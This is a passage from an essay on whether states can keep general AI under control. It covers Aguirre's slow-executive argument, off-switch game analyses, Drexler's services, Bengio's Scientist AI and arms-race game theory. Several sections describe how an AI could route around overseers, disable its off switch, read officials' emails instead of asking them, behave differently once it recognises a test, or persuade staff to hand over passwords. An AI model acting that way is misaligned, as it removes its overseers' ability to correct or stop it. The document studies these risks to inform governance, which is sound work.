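The trade-off is more serious, but less strict than it looks. Uuk and colleagues explain it by saying that people can't reliably control actions they can't predict. Yet a taxi passenger can be confident of arriving at the station without knowing which streets the driver will take. The passenger needs to predict only that the driver will go to the station and will pull over on request. A system can also ask what an ambiguous order means, which gives its operator both safety and control, though it adds some delay.

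The trade-off arises more often with general systems than with narrow ones. "Set the temperature to 20 degrees" has one sensible interpretation, whereas "reduce unrest in the northern provinces" has many, some of them atrocious. A state that gives broad orders to a general system must either let it fill in the details or spend a lot of time answering its questions.

### Control Inversion

In *Control Inversion* (November 2025), his longest argument about control, Anthony Aguirre contends that superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. Time is central to the argument. He had set out most of the reasoning a few months earlier in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025).

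Aguirre breaks meaningful human control into five requirements. People must be able to:

- understand what the system is doing and why
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

This standard is more useful than complete control because a system can meet some of the requirements and fail others. For example, most large language models today would do better on shutdown than on comprehension.

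He illustrates the difficulty with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of their company. If the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A decision that takes the executive ten minutes holds everyone else up for more than eight hours. The staff mean well, but they develop ways to route around the executive because the company can't function if it waits for every answer, and eventually most of the real authority moves to them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells the story in *Import AI 435* and finds it "quite persuasive" (Clark, 2025).

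The analogy is good because it applies even to a loyal system, which would still have to make most decisions itself. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that if he ran a thousand times faster than his supervisor and had to design a fusion reactor, he would probably make most of the decisions without asking, because waiting for answers would take so long.

But speed alone doesn't make control impossible. Stock trading is much too fast for people to supervise, so exchanges halt it automatically when prices fall too far. The executive could likewise install alarms and spending limits that run at the company's speed. Such limits work as long as somebody can specify in advance what should trigger them, which is feasible for share prices but much harder for a company or AI system that does many different kinds of things. The executive could also order the staff to wait for approval before doing anything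 important. In Clearer Thinking, Aguirre accepts that a system which has to keep coming back for feedback "runs at your speed". The owner then gives up much of the benefit of a fast system.

Aguirre's most ambitious claim is that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" instead of granting it. The executive's story supports part of this claim by showing how an owner could lose the ability to direct a company. But shareholders who understand very little about a company's daily work can still collect dividends and vote to replace its board. Whether a state in that position had lost power would depend on whether it could still enforce its few large decisions, such as shutting the system down.

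Aguirre's conclusion is also conditional. In March 2025 he argued that superintelligence is by nature beyond the reliable control of any human institution. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025), which announced the new paper, *Control Inversion*, reported that he was "more convinced than ever" that people would not control superintelligence "on the current development path". The paper allows that a safe route might exist in theory, if developers built formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would require developers to reverse nearly all their present priorities. A government could accept everything in the paper and still hope to be the one that takes the slow route.

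### States already govern general intelligences

Generality and autonomy are not enough to make a system uncontrollable, because states govern citizens who have both. Citizens have their own goals, many of which conflict with the government's, and nobody can read their minds, prove theorems about their behaviour or reliably predict what they will do. States still manage to collect taxes and keep most of their generals from seizing power.

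States control people without matching each person's variety. Laws forbid whole classes of action, however people carry them out. Salaries and prisons make cooperation more attractive than resistance, which amounts to lowering the value of resistance in the tax example. Governments also divide power, so that a minister who wants to steal from the treasury needs an accountant's help and must get past an auditor. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann open *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* with James Madison's remark that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", and look to this tradition for decentralised ways to reduce the dangers of AI.

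*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether a powerful AGI would try to subjugate people. Groups of agents that can hurt one another often settle into some kind of equilibrium, and the essay suggests that people and AGI might do the same.

The usual reply is that this works among people because they are roughly equal in ability. Even the strongest person has to sleep, and even the cleverest can't outwit a whole police force for long. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a large enough advantage in planning, persuasion and coordination would make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant, and that history often shows a stronger newcomer reshaping a place to suit itself. An equilibrium requires each side to be able to hurt the other, and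 if one side were far ahead, the weaker side couldn't.

AI models, unlike people, can also be copied. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he expects AI that could run as millions of copies of one model, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A plot by a thousand officials may fail because one of them talks, but a thousand copies of a model might all make the same choice. This undermines the division of power as well. If three auditors each have a 10% chance of missing a fraud and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with identical blind spots, all three miss it 10% of the time, the same as a single auditor. Buying from several providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would help only if the providers' models did not share the same weaknesses.

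But copying also helps the controllers. A developer can put a model through ten thousand simulated coups to see what it does, erasing its memory each time, which a state can't do with a prospective general. The developer can also inspect the model's internal activity and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. The value of these powers depends on whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is much less certain if the model can recognise a test.

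Incentives may transfer to AI less well than tests do. Fines and prison work because people have bodies, families and a limited number of years, and nobody knows what would deter an AI agent in the same way. States also have a mixed record of controlling people. Armies sometimes overthrow governments, and large companies, which are groups of people more capable than any individual, regularly influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them. The comparison with people shows that states can live with general, autonomous agents of about human ability, but it is much weaker evidence that they could live with agents far more capable than any human institution.

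### Generality, autonomy and superhuman ability

Generality itself causes two of these problems. It is harder to set limits in advance for a system that can do many things. This is the only part of the argument from Ashby's law that still applies once there is a working off switch. Operators also give a general system broader orders, which leave more to interpretation. These problems make control harder but not impossible.

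Instrumental convergence mainly concerns autonomy. It requires an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, and a general model that only answers questions has few opportunities to protect itself. A narrow system could in principle have an incentive to protect itself if it understood its own off switch, but most narrow systems do not. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that he finds autonomy more worrying than generality, and described autonomy and control as "almost antithetical". He thinks people could combine AI components and ordinary software into a highly general and highly capable system. In his proposal in Keep the Future Human, no single component would be close to AGI, and the whole would remain "strictly controllable".

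The slow executive argument and the reply about unequal ability concern systems that are much faster or more capable than people. They would also apply to a narrow superhuman system if it had enough freedom to act, although a system confined to one task has fewer ways to use its advantage. The undecidability proof applies to anything that can run arbitrary programs, including a laptop, so it shows little that is specific to superintelligence.

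A state that accepted these arguments would have good reason to avoid highly autonomous systems with superhuman abilities, but a weaker reason to avoid general ones. It could keep a general model that answers questions and waits for instructions, while being very careful with a narrow system that chooses military targets by itself. But new general systems increasingly come with autonomy, so a state that wants only their general abilities may have to remove it.

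## The view that controllability depends on design

Several researchers think that how controllable an AI system is depends almost entirely on its design. In their view, a system is hard to control because of how its developers set up its goals, memory, permissions and autonomy, and developers can change all four without narrowing what the system knows. If they are right, a state could ask for a general system with little autonomy instead of having to choose between a collection of narrow systems and a general system that might resist it.

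For example, the agent that processes 1,000 tax returns had a reason to resist its operator because it still had returns to finish. Suppose its developers instead started a fresh copy for every return, with no memory of the others, and scored it on that return alone. An order to stop between returns would then not lower its score, even though its knowledge of tax, computers and off switches would be unchanged.

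### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building all of general intelligence out of bounded tasks, an approach he called Comprehensive AI Services. A service does one job with limited resources, such as translating a document, and then stops. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. If a user needs something no existing service can do, the development services build and test one that can. Together, the services could eventually do anything an AGI could do, but none of them would need long-term goals.

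Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translation system might contain more knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics than any person has, because that knowledge helps it to translate. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, any computation not used for translation is wasted. Drexler answers the instrumental convergence argument by saying that resources and survival are useful to an agent with long-term goals, while a translation system's goal is met once it has translated the document.

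The translator is narrow because it does one task, but unlike a Go program, it could contain detailed information about off switches. Its safety would therefore depend on the limits of its goal instead of on lacking that information.

Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. He doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. For example, to write his comments he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays would divide that work. The services could learn their own ways of dividing a task, but then nobody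 might understand what each one was doing.

Ngo also asks what would coordinate the services. An overseer that combined them for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which would make the dispute about how well such an overseer could perform. Ngo grants that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent.

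Language models have given some support to both Ngo and Drexler. As Ngo expected, developers have found it efficient to put many abilities in one system, and one model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. But companies also use the same model in thousands of separate roles, each with its own instructions and tools, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

Drexler has since updated the idea in an essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which compares AI systems to the organisations that built spacecraft. Several models would propose competing plans, and people would choose between them with advice from other models. Specialised systems would then carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets while monitors looked for problems. Drexler accepts that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to seek power, but he thinks such goals depend on "design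 choices and task structures" and do not come automatically with high ability.

Bounded tasks are not always safe, however. The original tax agent would have finished after 1,000 returns, but it still gained by resisting. Making each task shorter than the time between possible interruptions removed the incentive to resist. "Reform the tax system by 2030" also has a deadline and a budget, but an agent with that task would have years in which to treat its operators as an obstacle. A state would have to divide the reform into short tasks, and Ngo and Drexler disagree about whether it could do so without losing most of the benefit.

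Drexler wrote in 2019 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can develop other services could also develop a dangerous AGI, so his design would make AGI easier to build. He thought somebody would probably build it unless others actively prevented it. He also warned that interacting services might begin to behave like an agent.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

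Another approach keeps the agent but changes its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has argued for years that machines should be uncertain about human wishes.

The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can either allow the action or press the off switch, and being off is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that U is +10 and a 20% chance that it is −20, while the human knows which is true. The robot's options have these expected values:

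- acting without asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing the action and waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 4, because the human presses the switch exactly when the action would do harm. This robot keeps its off switch working because the switch helps it achieve its goal.

In general, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0). The left side is the expected value of letting a fully informed, rational human choose, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average can't be smaller than the average of U or 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, letting the human choose is strictly better.

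The robot must also treat the human's decision as information about U. If lightning might switch it off at random, it should protect itself, because a strike would not be evidence about whether its plan is good. An operator's order is no more useful to the original tax agent than a lightning strike, because the agent's goal is to finish returns and the order doesn't change how many it has finished.

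The incentive disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that knows U is +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting, so it gains nothing from the human's choice. If the human might also make a mistake, the robot does better by acting. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 only when e is less than one third. The robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident:

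| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more generously, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they find the same pattern. Sometimes the robot is right to ignore the human. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler a big red off switch.

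That example is less reassuring when a government is in the toddler's position. As a machine learns more about people, it should become less uncertain about what they want. If it also becomes much better than they are at making decisions, it will have more reason to treat their choices as mistakes. Both changes weaken its incentive to defer to people, and they would occur in the systems that a state would find hardest to control by other means.

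Developers can't solve this by making the machine very uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty would ask for permission too often to be of much use. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone when the human is not fully rational. But that uncertainty may not be enough, as the last column of the table shows.

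*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational, when the two have different information. Suppose a system that manages an electricity grid detects a dangerous fault that doesn't appear on its operator's screen. The operator would sensibly cancel an order to disconnect the line, so a system that wanted to help the operator might disconnect it without asking. The system would no longer have this reason if it could show the operator convincing evidence of the fault.

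The machine might also have another way to learn what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a warning by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that such a machine may prefer to disable its switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide. A ministry's agent, for example, might read the minister's emails instead of waiting for an answer. *The Veto Variable* also cites work by Milli and others showing that when people give imperfect orders, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys. Yampolskiy's self-driving car acted on its passenger's underlying preferences when it took the passenger to a rest stop.

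The theorem assumes a robot whose goal is already to benefit the human. It explains why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to train a neural network to have that goal, which is a large part of the alignment problem. It also assumes one human with one set of preferences, whereas a state would have to decide whether the machine should defer to the president, the courts or the ministry that paid for it.

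### A general predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would avoid giving the most capable part of a system any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Researchers could ask it about medicine or climate change. Developers could use it as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do, and to help design safer superintelligence.

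The system would be highly general, so the proposal conflicts directly with the idea that generality makes AI hard to control. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a more formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). They think ordinary training can create goals that nobody chose. A model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their drives, such as the drive to survive, and a model that developers reward for pleasing people may learn to influence them. Their design has a separate defence against each of these problems.

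To keep the predictor from learning to imitate people, the training data would distinguish a fact from somebody's claim about it. "The bank is about to fail" would become "a blogger wrote on 3 May that the bank is about to fail". The predictor would then have to work out why the blogger wrote this, which might be because it was true or because the blogger was betting against the bank's shares. It would also treat "I don't want to die" as something a person wrote, and would have to explain the sentence instead of learning to say it.

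To keep the predictor from influencing events, Bengio and colleagues would never reward it in training for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because the prediction made depositors panic. Rewarding predictions that later came true would favour predictors that start bank runs. Bengio and colleagues would train theirs on a fixed set of data, so a prediction could not earn a better score by changing the world. They call this property "consequence invariance".

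Their proof concerns the chance that training would nevertheless produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm on purpose, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across its answers to many questions. Suppose it had to give misleading answers to 20 questions, and had a 10% chance of doing so on each by accident. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 10^−20. But if the same flaw could cause all 20, the chance might be close to 10%. The real proof is more complicated, but it also relies on such patterns being very rare and on training not pushing towards them.

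Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by what the predictor could reasonably infer from its data, so the proof doesn't cover hazards that the data doesn't reveal. They give requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. That step has to work on an enormous amount of text, in which many sentences mix facts, opinions and quotations.

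Progress since 2025 has been mainly theoretical. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal safety case, proposes experiments to test its assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) said that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says that Bengio's institute, Mila, is building Scientist AI. A government therefore cannot yet buy it in place of a language model.

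A government would also want AI to do things, and it is easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask which order would be most likely to end a protest and send that order to the police. Bengio and colleagues would put this kind of agency in separate code that people can audit, and have the predictor block actions that seem too dangerous. People can read a goal in a short program much more easily than they can find one among billions of numbers. But the July proof does not cover the larger system, and LawZero is still researching how to make such agents safe.

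### Constraints inside the planner

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, does want machines to have goals and make plans. He set out his "objective-driven" design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop AI that learns how the world works. An objective-driven system would work in four steps:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from what it perceives.
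2. A "world model" predicts what would happen after each possible series of actions.
3. Another part gives each prediction a cost, which depends on how well it completes the task and whether it breaks any safety rules.
4. The system carries out the actions with the lowest cost.

In LeCun's design, developers would build the basic safety rules into the third step, where the system could not change them by learning, and the system would check every plan against them before acting. LeCun contrasts this with a language model, which learns from examples to refuse harmful requests and may fail to refuse a new one.

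The rules have to be strict, however. Suppose a delivery robot can take a four-minute route through a playground or a six-minute route around it. If a rule forbids playgrounds, the robot takes the longer route. If its developers instead add a one-minute penalty for crossing the playground, that route counts as five minutes, and the robot still takes it because it is shorter than six.

Even a strict rule applies only to what the system predicts. If snow covers the playground and the robot doesn't recognise it, the robot will drive straight through because it doesn't predict that doing so breaks the rule. More planning ability could make this worse, since a planner that considers a million routes is more likely to find one that its world model wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that a powerful planner can turn a small ambiguity in its safety instructions into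 a disaster.

"Do not enter playgrounds" is also much easier to specify than "do not harm people" or "do not weaken the constitution". And because LeCun's machine chooses its actions for their consequences, instrumental convergence applies to it. A rule against interfering with the off switch would help if its developers could list or recognise all the ways of interfering. In 2025 LeCun's team at Meta used a world model that had learned mostly from video to plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. This is good evidence that the planning works for simple tasks, but it is little evidence about rules for a machine that understands politics.

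### Capability and power

These designs all change the AI system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put more emphasis on the controls around it. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it is able to do, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. A model may be capable of running a treasury, but it has no power over the money until somebody gives it access to the accounts. Officials could let it read the accounts but not make payments, or they could limit the size of each payment and require a signature for any above a certain amount.

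On this view, people decide how much power AI gets, even as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without a technical breakthrough or drastic new policies. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. Aguirre's slow executive would be doing a normal job, although the company would have to accept some delays.

The distinction is useful to a state because permissions are easier to check than goals. An auditor can list which accounts a model may use without understanding how the model thinks. The distinction also helps explain why the same general model can be harmless in one ministry and dangerous in another.

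But capability can produce power that nobody meant to grant. A model good enough at finding software flaws might gain access to the treasury by itself, and one good enough at persuasion might talk an official into handing over a password. Limits on permissions therefore work best when the system can't defeat whatever enforces them. People may also give AI systems power too readily, especially if they fear a rival will do so first.

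Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have an answer for superintelligence. They consider the concept incoherent as usually described, and they don't try to predict what comes after the advanced AI their essay discusses. They say they are stating a worldview, not defending a proposition against every objection. A reader who agrees with Aguirre about where AI is heading will find few arguments in the essay's opening that start from that view.

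### Feedback while the model runs

Control engineers have long managed machines they do not fully understand. They can keep a jet engine stable by continuously measuring and correcting a few important quantities, without predicting everything that happens inside it. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) want to treat language models and other generative models the same way.

They describe such a model as four nested processes. The innermost combines the words or other pieces of the input. The next passes the result through the layers of the network, and the third repeats this to generate an answer piece by piece. In the outermost process, the model interacts with users and the rest of the world. Engineers could measure and correct the model's behaviour in each process without retraining it.

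For example, they can estimate how negative a reply is becoming from the numbers inside a layer. Suppose the highest acceptable reading is 0.6. If the reading is 0.5, the controller does nothing, and if it is 0.9, the controller makes the smallest change to those numbers that lowers the reading to 0.6. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that this method made the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping its text natural. In a simulator, a similar method slowed a robot down without reducing its success at its tasks.

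This is some of the best evidence that engineers can control features of a general model without making it narrow. But the controller can correct only what its sensor detects. Negativity and speed are easy to define and measure, and nobody has an equally good sensor for disloyalty.

The outermost level is the most important one for agents, and Amo Alonso and Pavone call it the hardest to govern. A controller inside the model can read and change the numbers directly, but once the model is acting in the world, a supervisor can only send it messages and watch what it does, without knowing exactly how the world will respond. They compare this to a person trying to keep an increasingly autonomous agent within limits that nobody fully specified in advance. They would use such supervision as a last line of defence, because all the inner processes have finished by the time the supervisor sees an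 action.

They also describe a way to measure whether people can steer a model at all. In one test, researchers tried to make Gemma3-4B, a small model, write at different levels of formality, using up to five rounds of prompts. They counted a level as controllable if some series of prompts could reach it from at least 90% of starting points. After five rounds, barely half of the range was controllable. Formality doesn't matter much to a state, and other prompts or a larger model might do better. But the test shows that a model may follow instructions well enough to be useful and still be impossible to steer toward some of the outputs its users might want.

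Amo Alonso and Pavone write that their approach is "far from being a finished theory". Researchers have designed and tested the controllers one level at a time, so nobody knows how well they would work together. A correction at one level changes the conditions for the others, so two controllers that each work alone might interfere with each other.

### The burden of proof

These proposals make it hard to argue that general AI must be uncontrollable. They include a mathematical reason for a machine to accept correction, a plausible design for a general system without goals, and working controls on a few features of real models. But a government deciding what to buy needs evidence that the system itself is controllable, not only that its design could be.

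Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proof shows that the risk of losing control is 0.1% if its assumptions hold, and that the risk is 20% if they don't. A government that is 90% sure of the assumptions faces a total risk of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If it is only 70% sure, the risk is about 6.1%. In the earlier example, a state was better off with narrow AI when the risk from general AI was above 5%, so this drop in confidence would change its choice from general to narrow AI.

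Almost all of the risk in both cases comes from the chance that the assumptions are false. A better proof that reduced 0.1% to 0.001% would hardly help, but experiments on the assumptions might help a great deal. For the off-switch game, researchers would need to test whether a trained model is uncertain about people's wishes and treats their orders as evidence. For Scientist AI, they would need to build the step that separates facts from claims and check that the trained predictor's mistakes do not share a cause.

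People disagree about who should provide this evidence. Tegmark would make developers prove that a system is controllable before they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic policies based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A state can reduce this disagreement by asking for more evidence as it gives a system more power. A model that summarises reports needs much less evidence than one that can move money or give orders to soldiers.

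The evidence also has to cover how the state will use the system. A company might show that its model is controllable as a chatbot. If a ministry then gives the model permanent memory, access to payments and a goal that takes months to achieve, the ministry changes the features that these researchers think determine control, and it would need to test the model again.

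## The view that rivalry overrides the preference

A government that prefers narrow AI and doubts that general AI can be controlled might still build a general system because it fears falling behind a less cautious rival. Companies face similar pressure from competitors, and the argument about AI was first made about them.

### Tools and agents in competition

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He complained that it assumed AGI would be an agent. His alternative was an AGI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation, then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could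 almost always leave out that last step, and he expected AGI to be a tool by default because practically all software could run that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A computer rearranges its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input. People notice the few programs that require their input, but developers usually leave people out when their advice isn't worth the effort of getting it.

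Yudkowsky also doubted that human approval would add much safety. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could at least test the protein, but a minister can't test a plan for winning a war before using it.

Karnofsky expected the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their competitors did. He replied that anybody so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety research, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is a fair criticism of the institute, but it doesn't help much with rival states, because no police force can stop both.

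The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in two ways. The first is speed. If a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and its human supervisor takes another to approve it, making the program 100 times faster reduces the total from 2 seconds to 1.01. A competitor that uses the faster program without a supervisor needs only 0.01 seconds. Branwen describes a similar change in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. At first people chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

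The second advantage is intelligence, because a system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to think will learn more than one that has to work with whatever people give it. Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so with enough training the best agent should never perform worse than the best tool.

That proof compares only performance, but people who want tools are worried about control. Many of Branwen's examples of "actions" take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of a document to concentrate on. A state could allow those actions and still forbid a model from moving troops. Branwen accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. AI companies have since responded to that pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies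 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense.

This pressure favours autonomy, but not necessarily generality. Karnofsky's tool could be fully general, while a trading program is narrow and acts in microseconds. A state with narrow systems would therefore face the same pressure to remove people from its decisions. It would have a competitive reason to switch to a general system only if that system worked better.

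### Entente or suicide race

Dario Amodei set out the "entente" strategy in October 2024, in a passage that *The Hopium Wars* quotes. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

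Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued a few months earlier that no treaty could replace such a lead. He thought any government that took AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety would also realise that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind. The temptation to break a treaty, and the fear that the other side would break it first, would then be too great for the treaty to hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay that disagrees with him, quotes the passage.

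Tegmark replies that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls the AGI race a "suicide race" because he thinks an uncontrollable AGI would be a massive loss for both sides, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Amodei once had a similar worry. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025).

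There is some evidence that competition makes developers less careful. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Miles Brundage reports that outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. He acknowledges that part of this change came from better-organised testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. This evidence concerns companies, but a government in a hurry would probably buy its general AI from the same ones.

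### A game with two states

Invented numbers can show when rivalry would defeat a preference for narrow AI. Suppose that two identical states each choose between staying narrow and building general AI, without knowing what the other will do. As in the example with one state, narrow AI is worth 60, general AI is worth 100 and losing control costs 1,000. The chance of losing control is 1% for narrow AI and p for general AI. Two new rules connect the states:

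- A state that stays narrow while its rival builds loses 200, because it is now in a weaker position.
- If either state loses control of general AI, both lose 1,000. They lose it only once, even if both systems escape. A failure of narrow AI harms only its owner.

Each state can then expect the following:

| What the states do | Value to the state | p = 4% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| both stay narrow | 60 − 10 | 50 | 50 |
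| it builds alone | 100 − 1,000p | 60 | 0 |
| it stays narrow and its rival builds | 60 − 10 − 200 − 1,000p | −190 | −250 |
| both build | 100 − 1,000 × [1 − (1 − p)²] | about 22 | −90 |

When p is 4%, each state does better by building general AI, whatever its rival does. Building gives it 60 instead of 50 if the rival stays narrow, and 22 instead of −190 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 22, although each would get 50 if both stayed narrow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stay narrow would not solve it, because each state would gain 10 by breaking its promise if the other kept its own.

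When p is 10%, a state that builds against a narrow rival reduces its own value from 50 to 0. But if its rival builds, it should build too, since −90 is better than −250. Both staying narrow and both building are now stable, meaning neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each state wants to stay narrow as long as it believes the other will.

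One kind of dilemma changes to the other at p = 5%. This is also the threshold for a state with no rival, because a state whose rival stays with narrow AI faces the same choice. Below about 2.5% there is no dilemma, since both states do better when both build general AI.

A trust dilemma can still end in a race. At p = 10%, a state should stick to narrow AI only if it is at least 76% sure that its rival will too, so two governments that want narrow AI would still build general systems if each saw a 30% chance that the other was cheating.

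### The cost of falling behind

The fear of falling behind does not create the prisoner's dilemma. If a state lost nothing by falling behind, instead of 200, it would still gain 10 by building alone at p = 4%, and would still do better to build if its rival did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also finds, in its own model, that the harm from losing the race does not affect which kind of dilemma the states face.

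But that harm has a large effect on how much they need to trust each other. At p = 10%, the example gives:

| Cost of lagging | How sure a state must be that its rival will stay narrow |
|---|---|
| below 40 | it should stay narrow anyway |
| 100 | 55% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

The last row describes a state that considers life under a rival's AI as bad as losing control of AI. One of Tegmark's commenters thought this was a crucial disagreement, and suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than extinction. Someone with that view could accept much of what Tegmark says about the danger and still think restraint requires almost perfect trust.

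The political scientist James Fearon, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to think that falling behind in AI would do less harm. He argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker could never run a realistic test. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that fell behind could lose wealth and influence but would still be too dangerous to invade. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still race or attack.

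A state can also act alone to reduce its losses from lagging. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. In the example, cutting the loss from 200 to 100 would lower the confidence a state needs from 76% to 55%.

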